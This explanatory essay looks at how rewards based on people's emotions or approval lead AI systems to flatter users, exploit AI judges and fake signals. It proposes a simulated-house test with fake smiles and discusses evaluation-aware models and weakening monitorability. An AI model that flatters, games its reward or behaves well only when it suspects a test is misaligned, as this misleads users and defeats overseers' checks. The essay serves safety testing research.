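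The models had not become worse at telling who was at fault. Let H be the share of blameless posters that a model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and let z convert a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Psychologists who study detection then calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2,

where d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups and c how reluctant it is to endorse anyone. The original model, with H = 0.61 and F = 0.34, has d′ ≈ 0.69 and c ≈ 0.07. An invented flatterer with H = 0.75 and F = 0.49 has almost the same d′, about 0.70, but c has fallen to about −0.32. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern. The models still treated the two groups differently, but needed less persuading to take anyone's side.

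This is good evidence that a reward based on people's reactions can teach flattery, and that the flattery extends to people who have asked not to be flattered. During training the model usually could not distinguish the users who wanted validation, so it became more agreeable with everybody. When the researchers gave it each user's goal, it endorsed the validation-seekers at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed the others less. Standard tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change. Five of six publicly released models with this kind of training showed the same change, although they also differed from their originals in other ways. The controlled experiments used small models, simulated users and a single reply to each post, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real product.

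Flattery can also backfire with a simulated user. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) describes a conversation in which a model trained with RLVER endorsed a user's hostile view of a conflict. The user grew angrier and the emotion score fell to 10, whereas the untrained model had ended at 45. This is only one conversation, chosen by the developers of a rival method.

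Dialogue models can also learn to exploit a program that scores their conversations. The models in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) got higher scores from a small AI judge by writing very long replies, repeating affirmations and being excessively polite. Blocking the simpler tricks led to new ones, though a much stronger judge was harder to exploit. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a detector of human-sounding replies needed the rest of the conversation as input. Without it, training produced replies that sounded human but made no sense in context.

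Newer simulated users are harder to win over. In *EIBench* (2026), the simulated user's instructions state that "a single nice line" should not greatly reduce its anger or increase its trust, and that large improvements normally require several consistent turns. This makes crude flattery less effective, but a model that keeps flattering over several turns could still succeed. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on RLVER, warns that a reward that adapts to the conversation can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive.

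### A simulated house with fakes in it

A proper test has to offer the agent a fake expression and measure people's welfare independently of the expressions that earn it reward. Doing either in an ordinary home risks making the residents miserable, so it is best to start with a simulation.

Take a simulated house with four residents and a robot that hears and sees them.

1. Give each resident a hidden welfare score that changes with events such as meals, rest, company, interruptions and threats. Store it where neither the robot nor its reward function can read it.
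2. Generate each resident's face, gaze and voice from that score and from the situation. Include polite smiles, contented people who are not smiling, and one resident who hardly ever smiles.
3. Put fakes in the house, such as photographs, smiling masks, a laughing doll, recordings of warm voices and a button that forces everyone to smile.
4. Train robots at several levels of skill, from nearly random to as capable as the designer can afford.
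5. In every run, record the reward, each resident's true welfare and the time the robot spends on each fake.

Some fakes should be harder to reach than others. A photograph might lie on the table, while the button is in a locked cupboard and the key is in another room. A clumsy robot will then find only the photograph, and more skilful robots will show which harder fakes the reward also leads them to seek. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models playing games, varying how hard it is to cheat and measuring how often each model does so.

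The simulation should include gaze and voice because they let the robot fake signals in ways that a face alone would not. If the reward requires both a smile and a warm voice, the robot can combine the button with a recording. If it requires the resident to be looking at the robot, the robot might hang the photograph around its own neck. The robot can also earn more smiles without equipment by following the most cheerful resident and avoiding the sad one. The records should cover each resident separately, because average welfare might barely change when the robot does this.

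*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a simulation in which the agent reads a user's emotion through a noisy sensor and researchers score engagement separately from emotional alignment. Keeping two scores is a good idea. But the noise doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can't exploit it, and tests with random errors can't replace tests with fake expressions.

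For a chatbot, the hidden score could depend on what happens after the conversation. If the chatbot tells a simulated user that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, the user might feel better that evening but lose the friend a month later. The emotion score would record the relief but miss the lost friendship, which the hidden score would count. Like Zhang and colleagues with their Reddit posts, the designer should include people who are in the wrong and some who ask for honesty, and should vary how many simulated users want flattery. A different language model should play the users in the final test, since a chatbot can learn the quirks of the model it trained with.

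### Where the curves part

Suppose the designer rewards the robot for smiles and runs the test at six skill levels, with 20 runs at each. For comparison, the same kinds of robot also train in a house without fakes. All the numbers are invented.

| Skill level | Daily reward | True welfare | Time spent on fakes | True welfare in the house without fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random actions) | 12 | 0.50 | 2% | 0.50 |
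| 1 | 18 | 0.58 | 2% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.68 | 3% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.71 | 9% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 58 | 0.60 | 41% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 240 | 0.42 | 93% | 0.81 |

The reward alone would look like steady progress followed by a breakthrough. Reward and welfare rise together only through level 2, so anyone who stopped testing there would conclude that smiles are an excellent reward.

The reward and welfare curves begin to diverge at level 3, before welfare falls. Welfare rises by about 0.014 for each extra point of reward up to level 2, but by only 0.005 between levels 2 and 3. Level 3 is also the first level at which welfare is lower than in the house without fakes. At level 4, welfare is lower than at level 3, and at level 5 the residents would be better off with a robot that acted at random.

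The last column helps distinguish faking from other problems. If welfare had levelled off in both houses, then probably either the robot had run out of ways to help or smiles were a poor guide to welfare from the start. If welfare had risen while the reward stayed flat, the detector would be missing happiness, as it might with the resident who hardly ever smiles.

Averages can hide the runs that matter most. If 19 robots keep welfare at 0.80 and one finds the button and drives it down to 0.20, the average is 0.77, which looks like a slight disappointment. Even a clean result has limited force. If none of 20 independent runs finds a fake, the chance that a new run will could still be as high as

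1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

The designer can then repeat the test with a capped reward, a reward based on the robot's beliefs, or decoupled approval, in which the person judges a different action from the one the robot takes. If the curves now diverge at level 5 instead of level 3, the safeguard is useful for a robot that will stay at level 4. If the curves no longer diverge, either the safeguard has removed the incentive or no robot in the test was skilful enough to defeat it. Testing one level higher is the best way to find out, although it still leaves higher levels untested.

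Experimenters could also vary when the fakes appear, putting them in the house from the start in one set of runs and adding them in another only after the robot has learned to cook and tidy. The comparison would show whether a robot that first earned smiles by helping keeps helping or switches to the fakes as soon as they give more reward. Removing a favourite fake would show whether the robot goes back to work or searches for a replacement.

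Training at many levels takes a lot of compute, but forecasts might replace some of the runs. *SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that learns from a few training runs how the probabilities of correct behaviour, cheating and everything else change over time, then forecasts when cheating will appear in a run with different settings. The same three categories would work for the house, with helping in place of correct behaviour. The forecast would be least reliable for a fake that no robot had found in the earlier runs.

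### Environments that already exist

Researchers can build on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. It separates the reward an agent sees from a hidden score for how well the agent is doing. In one environment, an agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. It can water the tomatoes or step onto a square with a bucket, which makes every tomato look watered to the agent. The standard learning programs in the study learned to use the bucket.

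A designer could replace the grid's tomatoes with people who need attention and the bucket with a photograph, and have a first test running in a day. A grid works well for checking incentives because the agent learns quickly and every fake is easy to see. It can't reveal the weak spots of a real smile detector because it contains no faces. Finding those weak spots requires realistic images, and the detector should first go through the kind of dummy tests that ethologists ran on gulls.

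A grid could also include a simplified version of Byrnes's circuit, in which a resident's feelings affect the reward only while the flag is on. The experiment would mainly test whether the robot learns to keep the flag off. It only needs to compare how long the robot spends in a room with a sad resident and in an empty room next door. Adding a teddy bear that turns on the flag would show how much help the robot diverts from people to toys.

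To reward a robot for approval, the designer needs residents who form opinions of it and can change them. If residents discover one in ten of the robot's comforting lies, the designer can compare how often it lies under those conditions with how often it lies when discovery is impossible. A robot that lies only when it can't be discovered has learned to avoid discovery, as Byrnes's pessimistic side would have predicted.

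### What a simulation cannot show

A simulation leaves out any human weakness its designers didn't think of. If they didn't think of pity, no simulated resident will give in to a robot that whimpers, and the test will miss a trick that works on real people. A simulation can also include weaknesses that real people don't have. A simulated resident might laugh at the same joke 500 times a day, so that the robot learns to do nothing but tell it, although a real family would soon unplug the robot.

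The hidden welfare score also depends on someone's opinion of what welfare is. If it counts only pleasure, a robot that drugs everyone will get a perfect score on both the expression reward and welfare, and the two curves will never diverge. It would help to record several scores, including whether the residents are doing what they chose to do, and to look closely at any run in which the scores disagree. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) has the same problem. One of its exploitable rewards measures how far an answer agrees with the user's belief, and the researchers use separate criteria to score the "true" reward. They warn that these criteria are only proxies for their real preferences, and that maximising them would not be good in practice.

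A household robot that runs a modern language model could infer that it might be in a test, especially after finding a button that makes everyone smile, because the model contains information about tests. A small robot trained only in a simulated house lacks that information.

Suspicion does not prove that a model behaves differently, but it makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of cases, fakes smiles in 1 per cent of those and fakes them in 30 per cent of the rest (all three figures are invented). The test would find faking in

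0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.039,

or about 4 per cent of cases. In a home, where the model had no reason to suspect anything, the rate would be 30 per cent.

One remedy is to report the two groups separately, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The fakes can also be less conspicuous, such as a drawer of family photographs, which is ordinary in a house. A model can also flatter people without any props. Testing should also begin early in training, when the agent is less likely to recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists awareness of being evaluated as one reason that testing only a finished model is not enough, and argues that outside testers need the same access as a company's employees.

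The designer will also have to keep monitoring the robot once it is in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a common method, in which a second AI agent reviews the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some of them faster than they had expected. For a robot in a home, the simplest check is for someone to visit from time to time, send the robot out of the room and ask the family how they are. This check doesn't depend on interpreting the robot's actions or reasoning.
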